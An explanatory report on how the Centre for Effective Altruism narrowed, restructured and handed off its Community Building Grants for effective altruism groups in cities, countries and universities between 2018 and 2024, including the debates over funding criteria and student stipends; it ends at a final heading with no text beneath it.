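# How the Centre for Effective Altruism Narrowed Its Community Building Grants to Selected Cities and Countries

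## What were Community Building Grants, and why did CEA stop taking new applications in 2020?

Community Building Grants (CBG) pay people to organise local effective altruism groups. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time and money, and then act on the answer. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity based in Oxford, started the grants in 2018 and at first had no list of eligible places. The programme now supports a set of professional city and national groups. During 2026, CEA is moving grant assessment to EA Funds, a grantmaker that became part of CEA in 2025, according to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*.

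CEA's wider job is to support the EA community. It runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, an online discussion site, and advises and funds local groups. It was fairly small in the programme's early years. At the end of 2019 it had 18 full-time staff and two full-time contractors, and it had spent around $6.24 million that year, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*. About two-thirds of its funding came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of EA community building.

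In local groups, people interested in EA meet regularly in person at a university, in a city or across a country. Members read about and discuss the movement's ideas, go on retreats and talk through career plans. Many student groups run an introductory course of about eight weeks, known as a fellowship. CEA counted about 250 active groups in 42 countries in 2020, up from 176 the year before, according to *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*.

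### The launch in 2018

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018) described grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for individuals or groups, with a particular emphasis on groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time, paid organisers. Someone working full-time on a group would by default receive $35,000 for a year's living costs, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses. Grants ran for three months to a year. CEA did not employ the organisers and meant to leave them largely alone, apart from a short report each quarter and a full one at the end.

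The programme was selective from the start. CEA believed that some of the larger, established groups produced far more value than the average one. Before the grants, CEA and other organisations had mostly helped people start groups or spread a little support over many. The grants were an experiment in improving a few promising groups. CEA had considered this earlier but held back, partly because the people best able to run a group usually had other valuable things to do. It also worried about what it called entrenchment. People rarely start a rival group in a city that already has a stable one, so funding the first organisers could keep out better ones who came along later. By 2018 CEA thought the community had grown enough, and some groups had done well enough, to justify the risk.

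Applications were open from 21 February to 21 March 2018. Staff scored applicants on their ability, their understanding of EA and the potential of their group, weighted the three scores equally, and used the total as a guide. In October the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) reported 22 offers worth $623,000. Eighteen went to people who would work directly on their groups, and four to projects or general expenses. This was significantly more than CEA had expected to give. The applicants were better than it had foreseen, and it had come to think that the potential for indirect harm was smaller. CEA intended to expand the experiment if it succeeded. It described a possible future, a few years away, with the equivalent of 50 full-time organisers, five people to support them, and more than 100 group members a year going into high-priority positions.

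CEA planned to measure success in the first year by counting the members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and got at least as far as an interview. After that it would count the members who went on to work in those areas. It based its list of suitable roles on a somewhat narrower one from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the movement. In a comment on the EA Forum, where CEA also published the results, one reader objected that the 80,000 Hours list left out global poverty, animal welfare, mental health and climate change, although 54% of people in a survey of the movement had put one of those four first. CEA replied that it expected to accept any job at an organisation on the 80,000 Hours job board, which included poverty and animal welfare organisations, and to judge other cases one by one. CEA had itself warned that the measure might tempt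 organisers to push members towards jobs that did not suit them. The choice of measure mattered because it affected whether some grants appeared to have done much better than others, and CEA was about to act on a judgement of that kind.

A second round stayed open until 18 February 2019. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) capped the budget at $150,000, about a quarter of what it had offered in the first round, and set a higher bar. It wanted to finish an impact evaluation of the first grants before deciding whether to expand, so it limited this round to very promising cases that could not wait. CEA told a reader who asked about the timetable that the evaluation would take place around August 2019. It later wrote in the same thread that it had completed only the initial parts and had no plans to publish an evaluation before the end of 2020. It had prioritised fundraising, assessing grants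 and developing a strategy.

### The higher bar of October 2019

On 7 October 2019, CEA replaced fixed application rounds with year-round applications for new applicants, according to its *EA Community Building Grants* (2019). The process began with an expression of interest form, which people could fill in before deciding whether to apply. They could get early comments on their plans, then go through an assessment adapted to their case, which CEA expected to take eight to twelve weeks.

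So it became easier to approach CEA, but CEA raised its bar for funding again, and its best guess was that it would make only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants by the end of the year. At the 2018 default of $45,000 for a full-time organiser and expenses, that would pay for one or two people. Groups that already had grants were in a better position. CEA had just renewed several of them, including one-year grants for 1.6 full-time-equivalent organisers in Oxford and 1.5 in Cambridge. Over 2019 it made 30 grants worth $874,962, more than it had offered in the first round.

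CEA gave six reasons for the higher bar, and they are of very different weight.

One reason CEA gave was that the grants had varied a great deal in their impact, and that it now better understood which kinds would do most good. Siebe Rozendal, a commenter on CEA's EA Forum post, asked what this was based on. Harri Besceli, who led the programme, replied that staff looked mainly for members who had large opportunities to do good, such as a job offer from an organisation CEA thought impactful, and whom the group had greatly influenced, for instance by the member's own report. But staff had judged each group separately against these criteria and had not yet explicitly compared groups, so Besceli found it difficult to say more about the variance. Besceli hoped to share some lessons about which kinds of grant worked best, but would not commit to a date. CEA's claim may well have been right, and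 it fits the heavy tail CEA had assumed in 2018, but nobody outside CEA could have checked it.

Two more reasons concerned money. In its last fundraising round for the grants, CEA had raised slightly less than it expected. It also wanted larger reserves, so that it could always afford to renew existing grants and still fund an exceptional new one. CEA had so far provided most of the programme's money itself, but was now trying to raise most of it from outside donors. It is hard to tell how tight funding was, because the $1,755,921 that Open Philanthropy awarded CEA in September 2019 was for general support as well as community-building grants.

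The search for a new chief executive was the most short-lived of the six reasons. CEA did not want to commit a lot of money in advance to a young programme that a new leader might change. This was a fair worry, since CEA had gone through five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019, according to its *Mistakes we've made* (2024). But the trustees confirmed Max Dalton, the interim director, in the permanent post that same October.

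Staff time was a more important reason. Assessing applications took a lot of it, and CEA wanted to work on policies for salaries and conflicts of interest and to give existing grantees more support. The team was small, and in April 2020 *CEA's Plans for 2020* (Dalton, 2020) listed two full-time staff and one part-time contractor for all of CEA's work with groups. In its list of mistakes, CEA later quoted its 2019 statement about wanting more time to support grantees as one of the statements that had led organisers to expect more coaching and professional development than it could provide.

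The remaining reason was that the quality of applications had risen. CEA acknowledged that better applicants are a reason to spend more, but said its other considerations outweighed this. Better applicants would explain a higher bar for funding if the budget stayed the same, but they don't justify a smaller budget.

Rozendal also asked why CEA would concentrate on a few opportunities when community building is a long-term project and exploration should be enormously valuable so early in an international movement. Rozendal wondered whether CEA feared that some grants would do harm. Besceli thought the potential downsides were large, but would have favoured a narrower approach even without them. Besceli agreed that exploration mattered, but thought making more grants was a poor way to do it. With fewer grants to handle, staff would have more capacity to try different ways of supporting organisers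 and different types of project. This answer is sensible if staff time is the main constraint, but it depends on staff using the freed time for experiments, and CEA had already named several other uses for it.

Rozendal asked whether the programme was indeed short of capacity, because other funders would need to know. If they believed CEA was already funding all the good opportunities, Rozendal reasoned, groups without a CEA grant would struggle to find money elsewhere. No one in the thread answered the question.

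In May 2020 Peter Hurford, commenting on Dalton's plans, described a common failure over about five years: CEA would say it was doing something, others would then lose interest or be unable to get funding for it, and CEA would never do it. Dalton agreed, and added that CEA was making progress on following through and on welcoming others into neglected roles. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, was more torn. He thought the failures had mostly been failures of expectations, and did not much trust scattered small groups to do work that needs so much coordination.

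### The pause of August 2020

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) regranted $325,000 in the first half of 2020. Its progress update for that period lists five renewals and three new grants.

| Group | Grant | Paid staff | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA London | Renewal | 1 FTE | 1 year |
| EA France | Renewal | 1.2 FTE | 1 year |
| EA Toronto | Renewal | 0.5 FTE | 1 year |
| EA Norway | Renewal | 2 FTE | 1 year |
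| EA Berlin | Renewal | 0.5 FTE | 1 year |
| EA NYC | New | 2 FTE | 1 year |
| EA Brown | New | 0.5 FTE | 6 months |
| EA MIT | New | 0.5 FTE | 3 months |

New York accounts for nearly all of the new staffing, since the grants to Brown and MIT together come to less than five months of one person's full-time work. The New York grant is also a fair example of the experiments Besceli had in mind. CEA and the group's organisers ran an application round for a community director, and liked the applicants enough to offer two of them, Arushi Gupta and Aaron Mayer, jobs as co-directors. CEA had never before recruited for a specific location with a local group. The process took a relatively long time, and CEA did not expect to be able to do it for many places. By the end of the year, after a similar round for Cambridge, CEA was more hopeful and expected such rounds to become an important source of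 good grants. In 2021 it went further and chose the eligible places in advance.

On 3 July 2020, CEA announced that it would stop accepting new applications from 28 August. It said this was mainly because it wanted to spend the rest of the year on other parts of the programme, such as its assessment process and its approach to impact evaluation. Renewals continued as before. CEA would consider urgent applications case by case, and it kept the expression of interest form open. It expected to reopen applications around January 2021 but had not confirmed a timeline.

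CEA continued to make grants in 2020. The programme cost $1.32 million that year and funded the equivalent of 20 full-time organisers across 20 groups, with nine of the grants going to groups that had not had one before. The number of organisers was still well below the 50 that CEA had imagined in 2018. Support staffing fell even further short, with one full-time post and half of a manager's time instead of the five people CEA had once imagined.

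CEA made some progress on the overdue evaluation. For its 2020 review, it surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of the major 2019 grants. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA ideas, then estimated how much difference the group had made to each. It rated the group's influence as weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three. Even a weak rating could reflect a real change. One person with that rating had chosen a job on EA principles and said they would not have considered it without the group. But the survey covered only groups with grants, so it cannot show how much a paid organiser adds to what volunteers would have achieved. CEA also had doubts about the survey. Redesigning it had taken longer than planned, fewer people had responded than expected, and staff were not sure that the new version was much better than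 the old one.

January 2021 passed without CEA reopening applications or saying anything about doing so. On 8 March it added a note saying that applications were still closed, apologising, and promising an update on its plans by 1 June. It had made reopening a lower priority, and several group leaders told CEA they were disappointed with how it had handled the matter. CEA has since maintained that it was right not to reopen, and that its mistake was not telling organisers sooner.

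## How did CEA choose which cities and countries to fund in 2021?

The Centre for Effective Altruism published its promised update on 12 May 2021, almost three weeks before its own deadline. CBG would now fund new organisers only in 16 cities and countries, which CEA called key locations, and at 17 universities. Organisers everywhere else could apply for a salary from the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports projects to build up the movement.

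### The 16 key locations

In its announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism listed nine countries and seven cities. Nine of the 16 places already had a grant.

| | Had a grant in May 2021 | No grant in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Australia, Canada, Switzerland |
| Cities | London, New York City, Washington DC | Berlin, Boston, Oxford, San Francisco Bay Area |

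CEA chose the places with the largest numbers of highly engaged EAs, its term for people who understand the movement's principles, reason well about them and act on them in a significant way, for example in their choice of career. CEA estimated these numbers from several sources, including a survey of the movement and attendance at virtual events. It did not publish its estimates or say how many such people a place needed, so an organiser whose city was not chosen could not tell how close it had come.

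These sources allow only a rough count. Going to an online event shows an interest in EA, but someone can attend several without changing their plans. Attendance at EA Global: Reconnect is better evidence, because CEA held that event in March 2021 mainly for people who were already highly engaged. About 850 people attended, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2021). A rough count is probably good enough to show that London has a large community, but it is less reliable for deciding which place ranks sixteenth and which seventeenth.

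The count also depended partly on where CEA had already spent money. In the first quarter of 2021 CEA gave grants to national groups in Sweden, Norway, France, the Netherlands and Germany and to the city group in London, and all six places were on the list in May. If paid organisers produce more highly engaged members, as CEA hoped, a rule based on the number of such members favours places that have had organisers. Seven of the key locations had no current grant, but CEA had paid for half-time organisers in two of them, Berlin and Canada, as recently as 2020. The rule therefore made it harder for a new place to qualify, though that does not make it a bad rule, because members need a good group however they became involved.

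CEA had a separate rule for places it thought especially important for EA's growth around the world, and it expected to invest in them. After a preliminary analysis, it was confident about only one, India, which it did not add to the 16. It hoped to do a thorough analysis and find more such places once the key locations had organisers.

Being on the list did not guarantee a city or country a grant. CEA would still consider an organiser's past work and plans, how engaged or promising the group's members were, and the opportunities to produce more such members. People in the seven places without a grant also had to wait, because Besceli was leaving the job of running CBG and CEA would not announce dates for hiring rounds until it had found a successor. It hired Rob Gledhill, who was due to start in September, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update Q2 2021* (2021). In the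 meantime, people could register their interest, and CEA said it might consider an early application from someone who could not wait.

### Why CEA wanted a short list

In 2020, CEA ran open hiring rounds with the groups in New York and at Cambridge University, and it believed it had found strong organisers both times. But the rounds took a lot of staff time, and the programme was already busy with renewals and enquiries, so CEA had not managed to recruit full-time organisers in some of the cities and countries with many highly engaged members. To make time for more rounds in those places, it stopped considering new applications from most others.

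The evidence for hiring rounds was limited. CEA had run only two, and in the announcement it praised the people it had found but did not report how their groups had done since.

CEA had better figures on the shortage of paid organisers. In the first quarter of 2021, 33% of highly engaged EAs had a funded organiser in their city, rising to 36% in the second. CEA attributed the increase to a new organiser in Washington DC, whom it had funded to work quarter-time for six months. So CEA could reach many members quickly by starting with large communities. But the measure has an obvious weakness, because it counts members as having an organiser whether their city has two people working full-time or one working little more than a day a week.

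CEA also wanted to try more intensive support, such as group calls and one-to-one calls, with organisers in the key locations before possibly offering it to others. In December 2021, it admitted that it had had some conversations with existing grantees but had lacked the capacity to support them continuously. Starting with a few groups is a sensible way to test new support, but the largest communities are unusual, and a method that works in London might not suit a small group in a new city. CEA did not say when it would extend the support or what results would persuade it to do so.

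Money was less of an obstacle than in 2019. CEA reported in early 2021 that it had secured enough funding for two years of operation and expansion. It could have tried to hire enough people to assess applications from everywhere, but chose not to because it thought CBG would benefit from a narrower focus and that EAIF had the capacity and knowledge to assess the rest. CEA was hiring for other work, and Dalton had made hiring his main focus for 2021. But the new programme manager, Gledhill, replaced Besceli and was not an additional hire.

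### What happened to everyone else

Groups outside the list that already had a grant kept it until its term ended and could then apply to EAIF. This affected only about three groups, because CEA's two lists include 13 of the 16 that CBG was funding at the time, nine in key locations and four at universities. EA Israel seems to have been one of those affected. CEA renewed its half-time grant for 12 months in the second quarter of 2021, although Israel was not on the list. The quarter began in April, so CEA may have approved the renewal before the announcement.

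The change mattered more to groups that had never had a grant. EAIF had not previously funded local organisers, because CBG did. It would now usually ask CEA for its opinion of an application but make its own decision, using its own criteria. CEA expected those criteria to be roughly similar to CBG's. Buck Shlegeris, one of the fund's managers, would assess most of these applications.

The instructions for applying were confusing. CEA edited the announcement on 23 June 2021 because EAIF now accepted applications at any time and wanted organisers to apply to it directly. But the edited version still told organisers in all locations to fill in a single form that CEA's staff would monitor and pass on.

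The list only affected funding for salaries. Every group could still get personal advice, online resources and money for running costs such as events, books and websites from CEA. CEA also kept running online courses and reading groups that people could join from anywhere.

EAIF began funding organisers within a few months. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) lists seven grants for local organising, totalling about $162,000. They included $18,368 for a full-time organiser in Denmark for a year, $43,308 for two people to coordinate Spanish speakers, $20,322 for work in the United Arab Emirates and $11,837 for six months in Malaysia. The largest, $46,800, paid for a mixture of biosecurity research and community building, some of it in Boston, a key location that had no CBG grant in May. People far from CEA's chosen places could therefore get funding from EAIF, but the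 sums were modest compared with the roughly $420,000 that CEA had granted to groups in the first quarter of 2021 alone.

CEA may also have been too optimistic about the fund's capacity. By November, EAIF wanted to make more grants than it had money for, although it was confident of raising more. Its managers were also short of time. They published less detail about their decisions than before, and an assistant fund manager had usually led on group applications since September. But Daniel and colleagues thought that a shortage of good projects limited the fund more than a shortage of staff.

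### Did the largest groups need the most help?

Mathias, a commenter on the announcement, said that CEA's choice of universities made perfect sense but its choice of cities and countries made much less. Mathias guessed that a group's success depends heavily on its founders, and that large groups became large because capable people ran them. Those people would do fine as long as they had enough funding, so Mathias thought CEA's time would be better spent on smaller communities, and suggested Seattle, Austin, Warsaw, Moscow and Copenhagen. Mathias saw no reason to believe that Austin and Warsaw had much less potential than Stockholm and Prague.

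CEA agreed with the last point. It replied that, apart from India, it had chosen places based on the engaged members they already had rather than their potential. About half of these large communities had no paid organisers, and CEA wanted to fix that before considering where else EA might grow. It promised to include Mathias's cities in its later analysis. It also expected volunteer-run and EAIF-funded groups to keep growing.

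This is a good answer for the seven places without a grant. A large community can still lack anyone with the time to run it, and capable founders can leave. The Centre for Effective Altruism later gave the example of Stanford's student group, which became largely inactive in 2016 after people graduated and moved away, and had only one active member for a few years. Students leave more predictably than people in a city do, but a city group can also lose its best organisers.

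The answer is weaker for the nine places that already had paid organisers. Mathias accepted that they needed money, but asked why they should also get most of CEA's time. CEA could say that supporting a large group well reaches more people, but Mathias argued that the same support would make more difference to a small one. Neither side offered evidence on this point.

### Could CEA have expanded instead?

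Another commenter asked whether CEA was losing impact by not hiring more staff and supporting more groups, which it had apparently had the option to do. CEA replied that it was still working out what full-time organising should look like. It said a network of professionals in a city might need organisers with different skills, and different support from CEA, than a university group would. CEA's staff had limited time for hiring, testing and expanding, and it thought focusing now would let it expand faster in the long term.

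The commenter doubted this, arguing that focusing on a few places usually improves quality but reduces speed, and that there seemed to be many easy opportunities in other places, with no clear route for talented people to take them up full-time. The commenter also asked whether CEA was giving hiring a high enough priority. CEA did not answer that directly, but it encouraged people to apply to EAIF and said it was trying to cover only the opportunities it thought best given its skills, staff and strategy, not every worthwhile one.

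It makes sense to work out what a job involves before hiring many people to support it, but CBG had been paying organisers for three years by then. CEA might have known more about what worked if it had completed the evaluation it planned for 2019.

CEA's reply also depended on people outside the list knowing that they could apply to EAIF, and at least one national organiser nearly didn't apply. In a comment on CEA's December 2021 post, an organiser called Elliot wrote that when the group applied for funding, both EAIF and CBG "claimed not to be available to us". The advice on the EA Funds website was out of date. Elliot put the chance of success below 50%, but the group applied to EAIF and got the money. This was almost certainly Elliot Davies of EA Denmark, who received the Danish grant. Copenhagen was one of the five cities Mathias had suggested, so EAIF did fill one of those gaps. But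 other organisers may have read the same advice and given up, and they would not appear in any list of grants.

In a later EA Forum post, *What countries are worth funding*, the founder of Romania's first EA group said that EAIF had twice rejected their applications to fund full-time work, with little or no feedback. A fund manager told the founder that Romania was "not exactly a hub", so paying for community building there had a high opportunity cost unless the project was creative. The founder accepted that the applications might have failed for other reasons, but wanted EAIF to publish its criteria if it ranked countries. CEA's list did specify which places were eligible.

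One commenter, who had once done a short research project on how to choose countries, suspected that funders rely heavily on their view of the organisers' skills. The commenter added that these skills are hard to judge without a long track record, and that people probably need funding to build one. CEA's list created a similar problem for small communities, which needed many highly engaged members before CBG would consider paying someone to help attract them.

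## Why did university groups leave the programme, and who funded them next?

CEA was giving some universities extra help before it restricted CBG in May 2021. Early that year, CEA told a reader on the EA Forum that it offered additional calls to 19 groups at 16 universities and tried new programmes with them. It had picked these focus universities mainly because they had produced many highly influential people, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It gave less weight to university rankings, the growing influence of the region, and the quality of the group and its leaders. CEA later added Brown, whose group had a strong record, bringing the total to 17 universities, with 13 in the United States, three in England and one in Hong Kong.

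CEA had chosen cities and countries because of the engaged members already there. At universities, it hoped to engage students who mostly had not heard of EA yet, so it could select a university with hardly any existing group.

*Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%* (CEA Groups Team, 2021) reports that the number of universities with a funded organiser rose from six in 2020–21 to 13 in 2021–22. To attract applicants, CEA ran two retreats and paid potential organisers to plan their groups during an eight-week summer course. It approved 24 grants, but most were for part-time work, and together they funded only 7.4 full-time equivalents (FTE). At Columbia, four people shared 0.75 FTE. By mid-November, Cambridge had 3.5 FTE from all sources and Oxford had 2, while Chicago had 0.15, less than a day a week, and Caltech, Princeton and Hong Kong had none. CEA thought each of the 17 universities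 could use at least two full-time people.

### Two-year jobs on campus

In December 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that the Campus Specialist programme would replace Community Building Grants at universities. A specialist would work for CEA for at least two years and build a "Campus Centre" at a focus university, a large student group with an office and full-time staff. Someone with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States, or £42,200 to £46,300 in the UK. In 2018, the default grant for living costs had been $35,000. Specialists could spend 30% of their hours on other projects, and CEA would pay them six months' salary if it had to end the job early.

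Much of this responded to faults in the old grants, for which CEA apologised. Grants had lasted only a year, which made planning hard. Some organisers had feared losing both their income and a meaningful career if they fell short of standards that CEA itself called opaque. Others had only part-time funding and needed a second job. CEA also admitted that it had lacked a clear strategy for university groups and a systematic way to share good ideas between groups, and that it had not listened enough to organisers.

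A two-year job deals with the insecurity quite directly. Whether it was worth the cost depended on how much a specialist could achieve. CEA assumed that a specialist would help produce ten highly engaged graduates a year, each of whom would add $2 million of value annually over a 40-year career. Discounted at 20% a year, that comes to around $80 million. CEA said the real figure would be several times lower, because some of these people would have found EA anyway. The figure of ten graduates was partly a hope, since the best groups were producing about eight to ten before that correction. The $2 million was an assumption in line with a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours.

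CEA wanted at least a dozen Campus Centres by 2024, each helping eight or more people a year to start careers on important problems. A commenter from One for the World, a charity that encourages students to donate part of their future income, calculated that the plan could cost $17 million to $54 million a year at 17 universities. They asked how CEA would avoid overshadowing every other organisation on campus with a method it had not yet tested. CEA told another commenter that a specialist would probably have a good use for $3 million a year by 2025, and that one group already wanted to spend about $1 million.

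### The objection to elite universities

CEA's best evidence for concentrating on top universities came from an Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people whom it expected to have especially valuable careers from a longtermist perspective, which puts great weight on how the far future goes. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of all the impact respondents credited to EA groups of any kind. But these were also the four universities whose groups had CBG grants in May 2021. The groups may have done well because of their students, or because they had better organisers and more support, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

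One commenter found it hard to believe that a group at a top university was clearly more valuable than one at a mediocre university, and wondered if this was "a German thing". A university can also be excellent in computer science and ordinary in everything else. Another commenter replied that American universities are much more stratified, with the best perhaps a standard deviation above the fiftieth-ranked in admissions test scores.

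A third person was sceptical, noting that about a third of Nobel prizes had gone to people who took their first degree outside the world's top 100 universities, and that Penn State's honours college had test scores similar to Princeton's and about half as many students. The reply was that the other two-thirds of the prizes had gone to graduates of 100 universities out of roughly 30,000, so a small team should start with those. This is right if an organiser has to recruit from a whole campus, but if an honours college has already gathered the strongest students in one place, a big public university could do about as well as a small elite one.

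Another worry was that CEA was in effect setting a higher bar for students from some countries, since it is harder for a French or German student to attend a leading British or American university than for someone who grew up there. CEA replied that it had looked at what graduates went on to do as well as at rankings, and that it supported other universities in other ways. It was comparing its intensive and lighter programmes by the number of highly engaged EAs each produced per full-time member of staff. It also said the exact list mattered little for the moment, because most focus universities had no specialist yet. That was a fair reason not to lengthen the list, but it does not show that CEA had picked the right 17 universities.

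### A programme for new groups anywhere

The lighter programme was the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP). Jessica McCurdy, a former organiser of EA Yale, joined CEA to develop a process that two or three volunteers at any university could follow to start a group and get through its first semester. CEA gave them regular calls, a sample schedule, coaching on posters and stalls, help with running an introductory course, a stipend and money for expenses.

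CEA (2022) reported that seven groups took part in the autumn 2021 pilot and that 105 students finished a course, about 15 per group. The organisers' net promoter score was +75. CEA had described the pilot as for universities outside its focus list, but two of the seven, Berkeley and Georgetown, were on the list. The others included Carnegie Mellon and Brigham Young University–Idaho. In spring 2022 the programme grew to 30 groups with more than 60 organisers, although a later CEA post gave the number of groups as 32.

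By autumn it had doubled again. Joris, McCurdy and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective*, counted 63 groups in 21 countries and 112 organisers, 104 of whom received a stipend. Experienced organisers mentored them, meeting weekly at first and then every two weeks. All this took CEA's university team only about 0.9 full-time equivalents.

UGAP's own contribution is harder to estimate. Organisers from 27 groups reported that 55 to 66 members had become highly engaged that semester. Staff thought organisers tended to overestimate, and their own "very, very rough" guess was that 15 to 25 people were highly engaged because the groups existed. That guess covers everything the groups did, including what they would have done without UGAP. Of the 20 organisers who described what they would have done without the programme, half said their semester would have looked the same or very similar, and three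 said they would not have been organisers at all. Nearly all said they would have felt less supported or less confident. So UGAP probably made many organisers' work easier, but it often helped groups that would have existed anyway.

### Why CEA gave up the focus universities

By August 2022, CEA had ended all its focus university work, including the Campus Specialist programme it had announced the previous December. The head of the groups team explained that staff had tried to serve advanced university groups, new university groups, and city and national groups at the same time. According to CEA, demand for basic services at focus universities had more than tripled in a year. The team kept hiring to meet that demand, which left its head too little time on campuses to learn what organisers needed.

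Organisers had said they wanted more management and career stability before they would consider full-time work, and demand for the Campus Specialist programme was high. But weekly remote management calls were less useful than CEA had hoped. Some staff were more interested in work that did not fit the team, such as building up the field of AI safety directly. CEA thought the right person to lead such a programme might be someone who had already run a very successful Campus Centre, but few people had done that yet.

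CEA decided what to keep based on its track record and on who else was doing the work. UGAP had excellent ratings, and city and national grantees had become much more satisfied. At the focus universities, several others were already supporting organisers, including the Global Challenges Project, the Stanford and Cambridge groups, and Lightcone, which hosted a winter retreat. CEA worried that people would hesitate to try their own ideas if it seemed to "own" the whole field. It said there was some evidence that this had happened, but did not describe any. Hurford had made a similar complaint in 2020, that others lost interest in a project once CEA had said it was doing it.

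In CEA's own surveys, organisers rated support from others more highly than support from CEA. In January 2022, CEA asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate 13 kinds of support from CEA and eight from others on a scale of 1 to 7. CEA's support averaged 4.2 and support from others averaged 5.1. Organisers of earlier-stage groups, whom CEA surveyed after an event that month, gave averages of 4.8 and 5.4.

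These gaps are not large, and CEA pointed out several problems with the comparison. It had divided its own services more finely, which may have lowered their scores, and it had aimed some of its retreats at less involved organisers. It also noted that a service with a low average can still be very valuable to a few people, provided everyone else can ignore it. CEA did not say how many people had answered. The rival services included residencies run by the Stanford group and an online course from Cambridge, so some respondents may have been rating their own colleagues' work.

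CEA concluded that it had provided some meaningful value but might do better to leave the work to others if they wanted it and had the capacity. The scores are enough to support that conclusion, but they can't show that organisers would be better off without CEA's help. If others did not fill the gap, organisers would have less support.

### Open Philanthropy takes over

CEA referred university organisers to two new fellowships at Open Philanthropy for funding. The University Organizer Fellowship paid for organisers' time and their groups' expenses. The Century Fellowship, which was much more selective, offered people early in their careers two years of support worth more than $100,000 a year.

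Open Philanthropy dropped the restriction to 17 universities and would consider groups at any university in the world, whether they focused on EA, AI safety, forecasting, rationality or the long-term future. Bergal and Zabel, who explained the fellowships in August 2022, wanted to try recruiting people without relying on EA's philosophical arguments. Most people working on longtermist projects had arrived through those arguments, but many others would want to prevent human extinction without needing them. Paying organisers well could also look inconsistent in an EA group, which teaches its members to ask if money could do more good elsewhere, but an AI safety group wouldn't have this problem.

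The fellowship did not include mentoring or retreats, and Open Philanthropy referred organisers to UGAP and other programmes for those. By August it had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated. Bergal looked first for people who were open-minded and understood their subject. She was wary of ambitious organisers who lacked these qualities, because they could misrepresent important ideas to more students. She was less strict in places far from any EA community, where a better organiser was unlikely to appear soon.

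Zabel acknowledged that higher pay might attract people who did not share the funder's goals. But she thought good organisers mattered enough to justify paying $35 an hour instead of $20 if that raised the chance of a very strong group by five percentage points. She could not easily share the estimates behind this, partly because they included sensitive information.

The EA Infrastructure Fund stopped funding most university groups that same August because it was short of staff and believed Open Philanthropy could give the subject more thought. It had been accepting just under 85% of university groups, compared with about 68% at Open Philanthropy. The fund recognised that one funder's mistakes would now affect more groups. CEA had left partly so that it would not seem to own the field. Organisers of established student groups who wanted to be paid now had to rely mainly on Open Philanthropy,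 while UGAP still gave stipends to organisers of new groups.

As of April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.87 million through the University Organizer Fellowship since 2022. The money went to groups in more than 100 places, from Harvard and Oxford to Hanoi and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The total was far less than the sums people had discussed for Campus Centres, and it was spread much more widely.

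### EA groups return to CEA

Open Philanthropy handed the funding of EA student groups back to CEA after 31 December 2024. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) said that small grants to students took a lot of effort to do well, while the team now had many other things to fund. CEA's staff met organisers through mentoring and retreats, so they knew more about the groups than a funder that mostly read applications. Rose said that Open Philanthropy had been "an okay home" for the programme but was not set up to be an excellent one, and that it valued student groups as much as before.

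By then CEA had replaced UGAP, merging it in late 2023 into the Organiser Support Programme (OSP), which gives new and experienced organisers three weeks of mentoring before the semester and often more during it. CEA also suspended the guaranteed stipends for organisers of new groups because it believed the money could do more good elsewhere, according to *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team been Up to?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024). In 2024, 189 organisers from 34 countries took part in OSP.

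CEA had also started giving elite universities special attention again. In summer 2024 it began Early OSP, a more intensive version of OSP, for groups at ten universities, all of which had been on its 2021 list. CEA (2024) wanted at least ten exceptional groups by June 2027, each helping eight or more highly engaged people a year to take significant action, much the same target it had set for Campus Centres. This time it offered mentoring and a planning retreat but no two-year jobs. Applications for the groups' introductory courses averaged 32 that autumn, up from 14 a year earlier, according to *Joris P's quick takes*, a post by the team's leader, Joris Pijpers. However, CEA lacked full data for the earlier year, and course applications don't show how many people went on to change career.

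### The dispute over stipends

Rose also announced that Open Philanthropy would stop paying undergraduates to organise groups of any kind. It would still pay for expenses such as food and retreats, and for graduate students who ran groups on subjects other than EA. Rose called the decision difficult. According to Open Philanthropy's surveys, stipends made organisers more motivated and effective and increased their hours, and a few could not have organised without one. But organisers also said that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments. Rose thought students who were already explaining unusual ideas should not have to defend being paid as well. Rose gave no figures for either effect.

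Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected that Open Philanthropy was choosing a less cost-effective way of spending money to look frugal. He thought organisers would now find it harder to explain their funding, since they would have to say that paying them made sense by EA's principles but other people found it strange. Another commenter called this circular, arguing that if Open Philanthropy believed the bad impression outweighed the benefits, dropping stipends was the cost-effective choice.

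That reply seems right in principle, because a student group exists largely to attract students, and putting them off harms it. Whether the reply was right in this case depends on how many students the payments put off. The surveys recorded organisers' impressions of what others thought, which is weaker evidence than a drop in attendance would be.

The other objection was about who could afford to organise without a stipend. CEA did not replace the stipends. It said it lacked the capacity to set up payments for part-time organisers and shared some of the concerns, but would look into it (CEA, 2024). One organiser replied that a grant from Open Philanthropy had done the most to let them start their group, and feared that organising would become an activity for students with money. Another commenter guessed that few applicants had asked for funding because of financial difficulty. A third cited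 a survey in which 56% of full-time UK undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week.

Pijpers agreed that some people would probably not organise without a stipend and wanted to find out how many. A commenter on Rose's post had suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need, at no more than the usual campus wage. This would have protected some of the people most at risk and been easier to defend to other students. Open Philanthropy ended undergraduate stipends without that exception.

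### AI safety groups move to Kairos

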